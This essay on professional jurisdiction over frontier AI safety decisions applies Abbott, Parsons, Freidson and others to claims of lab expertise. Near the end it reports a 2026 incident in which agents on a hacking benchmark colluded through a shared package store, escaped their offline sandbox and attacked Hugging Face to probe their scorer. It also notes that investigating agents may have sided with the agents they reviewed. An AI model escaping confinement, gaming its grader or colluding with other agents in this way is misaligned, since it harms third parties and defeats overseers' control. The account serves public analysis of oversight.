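# Claims of unique technical competence and who governs AI safety

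## What professional jurisdiction means

Professional jurisdiction is an occupation's recognised control over a kind of work, including who may do it and who may judge it. Surgeons have it over operations, and lawyers over pleading in court. In 2026 there is a contest for jurisdiction over artificial intelligence (AI), and much of it is about who decides whether a company's new AI model is safe enough to release.

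The companies concerned are the frontier labs, the handful of firms that build the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) attributed their small number to the computing power, energy, capital and specialised skill the work requires. It also said that most AI expertise was likely to be in these firms, although several governments had set up institutes to build their own.

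Before a release, a lab tests the model for dangerous capabilities. Testers give it tasks that stand in for harmful ones, such as finding and exploiting a software flaw on a closed-off network, and record how often it succeeds and with how much help. Suppose a model manages six break-ins out of ten. That count alone doesn't determine whether the lab should release it. Somebody has to judge whether these were the right ten tasks, whether a more determined tester would have got the model to nine, and whether the planned safeguards would hold against a real attacker. Competent testers can disagree about all of that. How much risk the public should bear for the sake of a product isn't really a testing question.

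The labs mostly make these judgements themselves. Each publishes a safety framework, which sets out which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. This is self-regulation, in which the members of an industry write, apply and enforce the rules that bind them. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) credited the labs with investing more in safety than any law required, but placed their voluntary commitments among the weakest arrangements it examined, because the labs define what safety means, check themselves against that definition and interpret the results. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, separate the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop. On their account, the companies build and decide, independent evaluators can inspect and warn but cannot stop them, and governments can regulate only within their own borders.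 So the release question is partly about the model and partly about whose judgement counts, a kind of dispute that sociologists have long studied.

### Abbott's account: occupations compete for tasks

The theory that fits best comes from *The System of Professions* (1988), by the sociologist Andrew Abbott. Abbott began with the tasks that occupations perform. He used "jurisdiction" for the link between an occupation and its work. Because one occupation can take over another's tasks, he treated all occupations as competitors in a single system. Earlier writers had tended to follow one occupation at a time through a standard sequence of full-time work, a university course, an association, a licence and a code of ethics.

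An occupation claims a task by showing that it can "classify a problem, reason about it, and take action on it" (Abbott, quoted in *Muscling in and Making Space*, a study of surgical care for older people). These steps are usually called diagnosis, inference and treatment. A doctor names the illness, works out what it means for this patient, and prescribes. With a new AI model, diagnosis would be finding that it can break into ordinary company networks. Inference would be working out from that finding who might misuse the model and how much harm would follow. Treatment would be deciding to add safeguards, restrict access or hold the model back. A group can hold one part of this without the others. For example, an outside evaluator can have an excellent claim to the diagnosis but no say in the treatment.

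Abbott defines professions as "exclusive occupational groups applying somewhat abstract knowledge to particular cases", a definition that *Knowledge Claims, Jurisdictional Control and Professional Status* adopts. Frontier labs fit it only loosely, since they are companies and nobody needs a licence to work at one. But *Does bibliometric research confer legitimacy to research assessment practice?* reads Abbott's theory as covering expert organisations as well as individual professionals. The contest over a task is what matters here, and it doesn't depend on either side having formal qualifications.

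The abstract knowledge in that definition lets an occupation extend its claim to new problems or defend the ones it has. *A Disputed Hegemony*, a history of Dutch neurosurgery between 1930 and 1952, explains Abbott's term "abstraction" as defining existing problems in new ways that draw them into the profession's own domain. In one of Abbott's cases, psychiatrists in the 1920s challenged lawyers for control over how society responds to crime, which becomes a medical problem if it is seen as a symptom.

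Both sides of the AI debate describe the problem in terms that fit their own expertise. If loss of control over AI is above all a property of models, then the people to ask are those who train and study models. Rosenbacke and colleagues, most of whom work in medicine, economics or public health, reply that the debate has focused too much on the machine and neglected an institutional problem, which is whether identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to use the technical controls that exist. They may well be right, but their description also brings the problem within reach of people who study hospitals, audits and regulators, as Abbott would have expected.

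### Three arenas and six settlements

Occupations press their claims in three places. In law, they seek rules that reserve a task for them, such as medical licensing. In public opinion, they try to persuade people that they are the right ones to do it. In the workplace, the issue is who does the job from day to day, which can differ a good deal from what the statute says. Success in one place can help in another. *Nurse prescribing of medicines in Western European and Anglo-Saxon countries* (Kroezen, van Dijk and colleagues, 2011) cites Abbott's observation that professions in the United States build power through public opinion first and get legal protection afterwards.

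Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that in September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access, and Sam Altman of OpenAI committed to the same step. This strengthens the evaluators' position in the workplace arena, and perhaps in that of public opinion, but by itself it gives them no standing in the legal arena.

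Few contests end with a single winner because, as Abbott put it, "there are only so many full jurisdictions to go around". He called the outcome of a contest a settlement, and he distinguished five limited kinds besides full jurisdiction.

| Settlement | Who controls what | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|
| Full jurisdiction | One occupation controls the task and the standards for doing it | Doctors' hold on prescribing, before nurses gained any right to it |
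| Subordination | The incumbent directs the work, and another occupation carries out part of it | A nurse gives the drugs that a doctor has ordered |
| Intellectual jurisdiction | The incumbent keeps control of the knowledge but lets others practise | A nurse supplies a medicine under written instructions from a team of doctors, pharmacists and nurses |
| Division of labour | Two occupations hold separate parts of the task as equals | An architect designs a building and a structural engineer makes sure it stands |
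| Advisory jurisdiction | One occupation may interpret, soften or partly modify what another does | A hospital chaplain helps a family think through a treatment that the doctors have proposed |
| Client differentiation | Different practitioners do similar work for different clients | A high-street tax preparer serves wage earners, and a tax lawyer serves companies |

Kroezen and colleagues describe advisory jurisdiction as the weakest form of control. It most closely matches the position of evaluators who can inspect an AI system and warn about it but have no power to stop it.

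Nurse prescribing helps test how far a settlement follows from what people know. Kroezen and colleagues reviewed 124 publications and found seven countries in which nurses could legally prescribe. The terms ranged from independent prescribing to prescribing only under strict conditions and a doctor's supervision, and in most of the countries control stayed predominantly with doctors. Nurses' training also differs between countries, so knowledge presumably explains some of the variation. But the review found that prescribing rights tended to be wider where concern with efficiency drove the push for reform, which reflects what health systems needed and only indirectly what nurses knew. *An ideal-typical model for comparing interprofessional relations and skill mix* (Schönfelder and Nilsen, 2016) gives a similar contrast between Sweden and Germany. The two countries had almost the same number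 of nurses per physician, 2.9 and 3.0, yet many Swedish nurses worked in primary care with a high degree of autonomy while German nurses worked under doctors' authority.

Schönfelder and Nilsen also criticize Abbott's concept of jurisdiction for lacking testable parameters, which seems fair. The concept is useful for describing a contest but not much help in predicting who will win. They added their own measures, such as nurses' education and autonomy. Something similar is possible for AI, using Rosenbacke and colleagues' definition of control as the capacity to detect a serious problem, challenge the decision, and interrupt the action while that can still change the outcome. An evaluator who can detect and challenge but not interrupt has an advisory role, whatever their job title.

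### Earned by service, or won in the market?

Abbott explains how occupations win control but says less about whether they deserve it. An older school of sociology thought that, broadly, they did. Its best-known figure, the American sociologist Talcott Parsons, gave three criteria for a profession in his encyclopedia article *Professions*. Members need formal training that some institution vouches for. They also need skill in using what they have learned. Finally, the profession must have some institution that holds members to "socially responsible uses" of that skill. On this view, a profession gets autonomy in return for serving the public.

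From the 1960s, critics argued that the bargain flattered the professions, because an occupation did not need the admirable traits if it could convince the public that it had them. Eliot Freidson, a sociologist of medicine, argued that doctors had become dominant by controlling the terms of their own work and resisting outside interference. They even decided how work was divided between themselves and other health occupations. *Implementing AI in Radiotherapy* highlights Freidson's distinction between autonomy and technical expertise, which matters most here. Institutions create and maintain autonomy, so a brilliant engineer may have none, and a profession may have much more than its knowledge warrants. Freidson added that autonomy can leave a profession with a false sense of its own objectivity, since few people are in a position to correct it.

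In *The Rise of Professionalism* (1977), Magali Larson treated professions as market projects, or organised efforts to dominate the market for a kind of expertise. This idea was more revealing about doctors than it is about frontier labs, because everyone already knows that the labs sell a product. But it also gives us reason to be suspicious of standards. A safety rule that only the largest labs can afford to meet protects their market as well as the public. Regulatory capture is the usual term for an industry steering its regulator towards such rules for its own benefit.

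Parsons and Larson can both be right. A licence can keep out both quacks and competitors, and an occupation can sincerely believe in a standard that also benefits it financially. But Parsons's last criterion is more demanding than his critics tend to allow, because it requires an actual institution. In April 2026 *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported that there was no forum where labs had to justify their safety decisions. If that is correct, even Parsons's theory, the one most favourable to professions, would not yet support the autonomy the labs were exercising.

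### Drawing the line around the experts

Every claim to jurisdiction implies that some people's opinions on the matter do not count, or count for less. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, examined how scientists draw that line in public. He used "boundary work" to mean crediting science with selected characteristics in order to mark some other activity as "non-science". It lets scientists acquire authority and careers, deny both to "pseudoscientists", and protect their research from political interference.

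The word "selected" matters because scientists can stress different features of science against different rivals. One of Gieryn's cases was the speeches and popular writings of John Tyndall, a physicist and campaigner for science in Victorian England. Tyndall stressed against the clergy that science was practical and rested on experiment, but against engineers he stressed that it was theoretical and sought knowledge for its own sake. Neither description was false. Another case, closer to the subject of this report, was a 1982 National Academy of Sciences report on scientific communication and national security, where the rival was the state.

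Identifying boundary work doesn't show that the boundary is in the wrong place. Some people do know more than others, and a theory of expertise that covered only rhetoric would be of little use to a government choosing its advisers. Collins and Evans (2002) wrote *The Third Wave of Science Studies* partly to fix this problem. They wanted to treat expertise as something real that people acquire through work, and they began with their own experience as sociologists of science. Fieldworkers arrive in a laboratory with no expertise in its subject. After long immersion, they acquire interactional expertise, the ability to understand, question and discuss a field's work without being able to do it. They seldom acquire contributory expertise, the ability to do the work and add to it.

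Harry Collins is the standard example. Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* describes his more than three decades of engagement with researchers who hunt for gravitational waves, faint ripples in space from violent cosmic events. Collins could discuss the physics with them without practising it. A scientist in the same field complained to the sociologists that after two years the project manager "still didn't really know" what detecting the waves involved. A manager replied that coordinating the specialists was more technical than working at the bench. Collins and Evans resolved the dispute by adding another category, referred expertise. A good manager has contributed to some related science and so knows from experience what a contribution takes. Many people who might judge a frontier model without having built one, such as security researchers or people who have trained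 smaller models, seem to be in a similar position.

Much of the dispute is about whether that is enough to judge a release, and Collins and Evans give some support to both sides. They suggest that in science, more than in art, the people who do the work may be better judges of it than the critics are. A lab could cite this in its favor. But they have in mind esoteric questions, such as whether a detector has picked up a gravitational wave, and they deny that the same holds for science in the public domain, such as whether to eat British beef. Releasing a model that may affect millions of people seems much closer to the second kind of question. They also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialism. A researcher who trained a model has no particular authority on how a pathogen spreads, and a distinguished computer scientist who has never worked with a frontier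 model has little authority on what that model will do.

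## What frontier labs say only they can do

A competence claim is a claim that some group knows or can do something about a risk that others don't know or can't do. People who build AI, or used to, have made four distinct claims of this kind. The first is that only builders understand the technology. The second is that safety research needs frontier models, so careful companies have to build them. The third is that government is too slow or has too few experts. The fourth is that labs should devise the safeguards that others then adopt. Few people make all four, and several of those who make one have also said things that count against it.

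### Only builders understand the technology

On NBC's *Meet the Press* on May 14, 2023, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt said there was "no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible" and nobody in government "who could get it right", according to Al-Sibai in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*. He wanted the existing companies to set the boundaries. Hetzner, in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation*, adds that Schmidt expected early regulation to be too restrictive and preferred an agreement among "the key players" not to race to the bottom.

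Schmidt no longer ran Google by then, so he wasn't stating a lab's official position. His claim also seems too strong. Outsiders can acquire interactional expertise, as Harry Collins did with gravitational waves. Builders also often misjudge what is possible. Matthew Rahtz, a Google engineer with three years' experience evaluating AI capabilities, called the recent pace of progress "a shock" in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter from AI company employees.

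Schmidt has not held to the claim either. In December 2024 he told ABC News that government had a role and that technologists should not be the only ones deciding, a view he credited to the late Henry Kissinger (Confino, 2024, *Ex–Google CEO Eric Schmidt warns that when AI starts to self-improve*). At an Axios event that MeriTalk covered, he said AI was moving past what governments understood, yet backed international bodies like the International Atomic Energy Agency. MIT Sloan quotes him asking how anyone would get chief executives "driven by revenue" to agree on anything, a question that also applies to his own 2023 proposal.

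### Careful companies must build the models they study

Anthropic's founding argument, set out in *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023), starts from the idea that researchers have to test safety methods on real systems. Small models might be enough if they behaved like large ones, but Anthropic thought they did not. It argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, that some safety techniques work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a technique holds up as models grow. It also argued that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, convincing evidence of that will probably have to come from large models.

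Anthropic concluded that safety research requires an institution that can "work with large models and prioritize safety". An institution can work with a large model without building one, so an outside institute with deep access to somebody else's model would satisfy most of Anthropic's reasons. Justifying a company that trains its own models takes another premise, for instance that rivals would refuse the access or ignore the results. The document offers a similar premise when it says that research isn't enough without an organisation that can put the findings into real systems quickly. That is a fair reason for wanting careful builders to exist, but it doesn't follow that they should judge their own work. Anthropic did not say they should, and in the same document it announced plans to let an independent organisation evaluate its models.

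A careful company may speed up the very thing it worries about. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, and its answer is what Amodei calls the "Race to the Top", described most fully in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026). In his account, a company builds carefully and publishes its safety techniques, which rivals can copy. Its reputation attracts good staff, so rivals match its practices to compete for them. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic. After a few such messages, he says, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice.

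The mechanism is plausible, but the evidence for it here is one chief executive's recollection. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, worries that some candidates name a practice because they want to fit in at Anthropic, which would mislead rivals about what recruits care about. His larger objection is that Anthropic draws other labs into a race towards superintelligence as well as one towards safer practice, and that even the best current practice falls far short of what superintelligence requires. Amodei partly agrees, conceding that the Race to the Top works best for the company in front and that being in front accelerates the field. Whether the trade-off is worthwhile depends largely on how far short current practice falls, and the two disagree about that.

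### Government is too slow and has too few experts

Fortune (April 2023) quoted Schmidt as expecting a "clumsy" government response because so few people in government understood AI. Amodei has made a similar complaint about government's speed. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he compared political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. He argued that in the several years Congress can need to pass a law, AI can go from an amusing toy to something that reshapes the world.

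People with no stake in a lab say much the same. *Nirvana AI Governance* (2025) lists lack of technical expertise, poor information and slow response among government's weaknesses. Its main point, a reasonable one, is that anyone who proposes licences or audits has to show that government would do better than the companies, not just point out the companies' faults. The paper adds that self-regulation sometimes works, especially where users can see the improvement. That offers little reassurance about dangerous capabilities, because someone who uses a chatbot to write emails can't see whether it would also help somebody make a weapon.

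People draw different conclusions from the same complaint about government. Schmidt inferred in 2023 that industry should go first, while Amodei inferred that government needs more power soon. In his June essay, he asks for mandatory outside testing of the largest models for four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Government could then block or reverse a release, much as the US Federal Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft. Government is slow, but we can't tell from that alone who should decide. Government can also reduce its shortage of experts by hiring more of them.

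The claim that only the labs can do this work is sometimes accompanied by the argument that AI is inevitable. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of US Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, found that industry witnesses frequently presented AI as unavoidable. William Dally of the chip maker Nvidia told senators that the "genie is already out of the bottle", and Senator Cory Booker had used the same image at an earlier hearing. If they were right, that would also count against the labs, because they couldn't govern a technology that nobody could stop.

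### Labs should write the safeguards that others adopt

Anthropic made its version of this claim in its campaign for transparency laws, which began in 2025. It proposed a legal requirement to publish a safety framework, modelled on its own framework and similar documents from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft. Such a law would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures that were then voluntary, and would make the labs' existing practice the standard for everyone.

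There is a good case for starting from existing practice, since the people who have run the tests know which ones work. But by Amodei's own account, the labs' record at writing rules in advance is mixed. In a footnote to the June essay, he says that rigid safety requirements can lead a company to put 95% of its compliance effort into things that matter very little, while some of the biggest risks go unlisted. He adds that Anthropic has seen this problem several times in its own voluntary frameworks. He uses it to explain why early legislation was risky, but it also suggests that expertise gives a lab less foresight than one might hope.

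Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, raised a different objection in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argued that relying too much on industry for technical standards creates a democratic deficit, because many of the choices involve values and should be made by people who answer to the public. They proposed that governments set the goals and license private regulators, whose services the companies would have to buy. Amodei's June essay lists this as one way to organise outside testing.

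### Builders in Amodei's essays of 2026

Amodei gives builders a large role in managing the risk but also treats them as a source of it. In a January 2026 essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* quotes at length, he called AI companies the "next tier of risk" after authoritarian governments. His reasons were that they control large data centres, train the models, have the greatest expertise in using them, and in some cases reach tens or hundreds of millions of people every day. Expertise is usually offered as a reason to trust the labs, but it can also be part of what makes them dangerous, as he argues here. In June he added that AI may soon be too capable to entrust fully to either companies or governments.

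In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for labs to slow the improvement of their models so that safety work could keep up. Amodei wanted this because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had recently attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. In the first step of his plan, each lab would admit embedded evaluators, who are outsiders with employee-level access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common standards and limits, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones.

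In this essay, Amodei uses Anthropic's founding argument, now as a reason to slow down. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because studying the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying, so extra time would be useful. That time would mostly go to research on frontier models, which again puts the labs at the centre of the work.

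In the November essay, Amodei asks for more law, which suggests that he does not want exclusive control. He writes that the risks depend on "the people who build it, and the societies that govern it". Builders choose how to train and test a model and whether to hold it back, and he accepts that the law may have to require them to take these steps. His five principles for legislation are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI improving AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei also says that US states should be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and that complying with the rules should not protect a company from liability.

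Anthropic wants the law to require more than the company has committed to on its own. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before a new frontier model helps to improve the next one, while Amodei proposes that the law require 60 to 90 days. The difference fits his view that competition pushes companies to lower their standards, and it is a good reason not to rely on voluntary promises, including Anthropic's.

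The media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) is much more critical of the September essay in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*. He grants that Amodei is sincere but argues that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself, on terms that all benefit Anthropic. This overstates Amodei's position, because the June essay had already asked for the government to have the power to block releases. Karpf also objects to the industry outlining its own regulation, and points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling Anthropic's shares to the public. These two points are harder to answer.

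### Where the companies differ

OpenAI has asked for an outside authority too. On May 16, 2023, two days after Schmidt's interview, Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that the country should create an agency to grant and revoke licences for AI projects above a certain level of capability. That request conflicts with Schmidt's view of government, although Magali Larson would have pointed out that a licence also keeps out competitors. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes Altman in September 2026 agreeing with Amodei on the need for pacing and saying it had been a main topic of discussion at OpenAI for weeks.

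Some lab researchers had publicly opposed self-regulation by then. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) concluded that self-regulation was unlikely to protect the public sufficiently and that government would have to intervene, possibly through licensing. The paper's 24 authors included people at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, but according to a note in the paper, being listed did not imply that an author agreed with every claim or that an employer endorsed it. The paper is therefore good evidence that informed people inside the labs rejected Schmidt's conclusion, but weaker evidence of what the companies wanted.

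Senior people at Google DeepMind and Meta, including DeepMind's chief strategy officer and Meta AI's chief scientist, signed the employees' letter of July 2026. One Google researcher commented there that DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, had publicly supported having the ability to slow down. Meta had earlier taken the most distinctive position of the four companies. In an open letter of July 2024, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that freely downloadable models would be safer because many outsiders could scrutinize them. His argument suited Meta, which was giving its models away, but it contradicts the idea that only a model's builder is competent to examine it.

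### Is this a bid for jurisdiction?

In Abbott's terms, the labs claim diagnosis, inference and treatment. Schmidt's position in May 2023 was a bid for full jurisdiction, because he denied that outsiders could even judge the work. The licensing agency Altman proposed and the power to block releases Amodei proposed would give government the final decision. But if the law were based on what the labs already do, they might still control the knowledge, which Abbott calls intellectual jurisdiction.

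The labs would be an unusual profession because they have no licence, their staff have no common training, and no disciplinary body can expel a company for bad conduct. Labs compete, as doctors and lawyers do, but doctors and lawyers have associations that speak for them and can set rules for all of them. Labs that tried to agree on limits to their own progress could run into legal trouble, which is why Amodei says that some forms of coordination need government support. Even if all the labs wanted to govern themselves as a profession, they probably couldn't do so without the state's help. Doctors also depend on the state for their licences.

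### Companies, or the people they employ?

The competence may belong to the employees more than to the companies. According to Anthropic's own history, members of its founding team had led the training of GPT-3, an OpenAI model, so they brought a good deal of know-how from one lab to another. Amodei's story about recruits also depends on people moving between labs. An employee who leaves can't take the computing power, the models or the records of how people use them, but a company can share access to them, and a law can compel it to. Much of what only a lab can do therefore seems to come from what it owns, more than from what only its staff could understand.

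In July 2026, employees of different AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on the letter at its launch on July 28, and the number of signatories later reached 1,171. The signatories, who have excellent claims to contributory expertise, wrote that each company was under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacked both the technical and the governance tools to slow everyone together.

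Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist both signed the letter, so it was hardly a revolt against management. The signatories chose themselves and can't speak for colleagues who didn't sign. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wanted labs to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. The letter is evidence that AI researchers at rival firms share a concern and can act on it together, but they still have no common rules and no way to discipline anyone.

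In 2025 the legal scholar Chinmayi Sharma proposed requiring AI engineers to have a licence to build commercial products. They would complete standardised training, prove their competence and follow binding technical and ethical standards. Professional tribunals could investigate malpractice and end an engineer's career. Sharma agrees that government lacks the expertise and agility to make AI safe on its own, but wants to move control of design from companies to engineers, who could then refuse an order to ship something unsafe.

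Sharma's leading example is the rush to build AI tools for COVID-19. Developers produced hundreds within months, some in four weeks or less, and later studies found that the developers had made basic errors in training or testing them. None was ready for real patients, yet hospitals were already using them. A licensed engineer who released a tool in that state would have risked losing their license.

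Another legal scholar, Bryan Choi, has doubted that a professional standard of care suits AI engineers, because the field is young and has no agreed standards. Sharma replies that the field should professionalise for this very reason. The reply works better for medical tools, where people already know a lot about proper testing, than for frontier models. In 2023 Anthropic wrote that nobody knew how to train very powerful systems to be reliably safe, and a tribunal can't easily punish departures from a standard that doesn't exist. It could still punish an engineer who hid a test result. Licensing would also provide the institution that Parsons said a profession must have. But insiders would still be judging each other, as engineers rather than as companies.

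### The strong claim and the weak claim

The strong claim is that the frontier labs must decide which models are too dangerous to release and which safeguards are enough, because nobody outside the labs is able to judge. The weak claim is that whoever makes those decisions needs knowledge, access or cooperation that only the labs and their employees can provide.

The strong claim implies the weak one, but the weak one can be true alone. A regulator with the legal power to inspect a lab, question its engineers and block a release would depend on the lab for information, as the weak claim says, but could still overrule it. A single outside body that judged releases well would refute the strong claim. The weak claim applies only to finer decisions, such as whether a particular model, with particular safeguards, should go on general sale. A government can restrict chip sales or forbid a whole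 class of models without any lab's help. Schmidt made the strong claim in May 2023. Altman's call for a licensing agency and Amodei's 2026 proposals require only the weak one.

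## Does knowing more give a right to decide?

Decision authority is the recognised right to make a binding choice. An expert witness doesn't have it, since a judge may believe everything the witness says and still decide the case differently. Anyone who wants to get from what the frontier labs know to what they may decide therefore needs an argument. The fullest version has four premises and a conclusion:

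1. Governing the risks of AI takes certain technical knowledge.
2. Only the frontier labs have that knowledge.
3. Nobody else can get it in time, whether by hiring people, teaching them or inspecting the labs.
4. The labs will use what they know for the public's benefit.
5. Therefore, the labs should decide.

Eric Schmidt came close to this in 2023, but few people would agree with all five lines. Someone can accept much of the argument and still reject the conclusion. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) assume that developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, that regulators have limited expertise and information, and that developers' incentives don't match the public interest. So they want the law to set broad principles, regulators and third parties to watch closely how labs follow them, and governments to urgently build their own capacity.

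### Facts about the model and choices about risk

Premise 1 seems true of the factual part of the work. When OpenAI measures how well a model can hack, it switches off some of the safeguards that protect the public version. According to its technical report of August 2026, it does this to learn the most a model can do before designing safeguards to match, which is a sensible reason. A regulator who didn't understand this might think the practice reckless and forbid it, and then nobody would know how dangerous the model was.

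But governing a risk also involves questions that technical knowledge can't settle. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), Alvin Weinberg, a nuclear physicist who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, defined a trans-scientific question as one that "can be asked of science and yet which cannot be answered by science". One example was whether a very small dose of radiation causes mutations. Detecting a rise of half a percent in the mutation rate of mice, with 95% confidence, would take about eight billion mice. The question has a true answer, but the experiment is impractical. He thought the odds of extremely rare accidents were similarly impractical to measure, and he also counted judgements of value as trans-scientific.

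A lab deciding whether to release a model faces both difficulties. It can count how often the model breaks into a practice network, but it can't repeat the release thousands of times to see how often disaster follows, so any figure for the chance of a catastrophe rests largely on judgement. Even people who agreed on the figure might disagree about whether getting a useful drug a year earlier justifies a 1% chance of a week without online banking, and training models doesn't make anyone better at answering that question.

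A defender of the labs could reply that facts and values can't be separated so neatly. The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make a value judgement whenever they decide that they have enough evidence, because how much is enough depends on how bad a mistake would be. So the people who run the tests have to make some of the value judgements. If an alarm goes off during a test, for example, the engineer on call has to decide whether it is serious enough to stop the test, because there is no time to consult a parliament.

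This seems right about the engineer. But somebody else can set the stopping threshold beforehand and check afterwards how the engineer applied it. Rudner's point may even favour outside scrutiny, since it means work that looks purely technical contains choices about the public's safety.

### What only a lab can see

The best recent evidence on premises 2 and 3 comes from an incident at OpenAI in July 2026. The company was testing models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking exercises. In each, an AI agent (a model that uses software tools to work through a task by itself) must break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data called a flag. Some of the exercises may be impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that there were 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved.

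Agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI meant them to work offline and alone, but they found they could leave notes for one another in a shared store of software packages, and they exploited flaws in it to reach the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

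The agents didn't need the answers, because within hours of setting up their message board they had worked out how to generate any flag. But in their written reasoning they assumed that the automated scorer would fail an agent that had got its flag the wrong way, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how agents got their flags, so the attack gained them nothing.

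At first, only OpenAI could have pieced most of this together, because it held:

- the agents' unedited reasoning, in about 1,300 transcripts that were mostly very long
- the unreleased model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI has since locked away even from its own researchers
- the training history, in which similar cheating had become more common and had sometimes earned a reward
- the alerts from its monitoring systems, and the record of what staff did about them

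Outsiders noticed the lack of this material immediately. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reported that basic questions, including how the model had rationalised its behaviour, were still unanswered days after OpenAI admitted responsibility. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions, saying the company was still investigating.

But a company can have the records without knowing what is in them. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on July 16, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). OpenAI didn't discover that its own agents had carried out the attack until July 20, a week after it had ended.

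Outsiders have found other problems that the labs had missed or had not made public. Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times, reports that independent security researchers found bugs that let them read OpenAI employees' internal messages, as well as weaknesses that would have exposed the company's code and users' ChatGPT conversations. The researchers say OpenAI at first disregarded them. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, had already documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

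Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the July incident for OpenAI. They spent six days on site over three visits and produced a detailed account of what the agents did and why. They also made mistakes that an insider might not have made. For example, they thought "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects, and they learned on the third visit that it was an agent's name.

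Their success depended on help from OpenAI, which gave them the transcripts, let them question nine of its researchers, and supplied about $400,000 of free computing on its models. When they reported that their first set of about 285 transcripts was incomplete, OpenAI invited them back and shared a much fuller set. So premise 2 is false as stated, because outsiders can acquire the knowledge once they have the lab's material.

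### Could anyone else catch up in time?

Premise 3 is harder to dismiss. More than 50 agents joined the message board within a few hours of the first message, and the attack on Hugging Face took about three days. A quarterly inspector would have missed it. Even afterwards, there was far too much material for three people to read, so the investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues warn that these agents made errors, often sided with the agents whose transcripts they were reading, and could have lied without the investigators noticing.

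However, OpenAI's staff missed the attack too, although they were in the building. The speed of AI agents is a problem for insiders as well as outsiders. Better automated monitoring might solve it, and an outside body could insist on that monitoring without being able to build it. Schuett and colleagues argue that regulators are better placed to assess whether a company's practices are adequate than to set detailed rules. Somebody who couldn't have written the monitoring software can still ask why nobody stopped the test when an alarm went off.

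The argument from speed is also much stronger for stopping a test than for releasing a model. Lab staff need to be able to shut down a test at once, but a release can usually wait a few weeks while others look at the evidence. Waiting has drawbacks, which may be large if the model is useful, but an outside body can weigh them. Governments can also hire people who have worked in the labs. Premise 3 gives lab staff a good claim to act first in an emergency, but only a weak claim to make the final decision on releases.

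### Will the labs use what they know for the public?

There is a respectable case for premise 4. The people who run the labs would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, and a serious accident would be terrible for business. After the July incident, OpenAI locked away the model that had led the attack, delayed its largest training runs and put off the release of its next model, Astra. It also published a long technical report and invited outside investigators in. Platformer pointed out that US law did not require OpenAI to reveal so much. In September, Sam Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public until it could make "confident safety decisions". These steps cost money, and a company that cared only about this quarter's sales would be unlikely to have taken them all.

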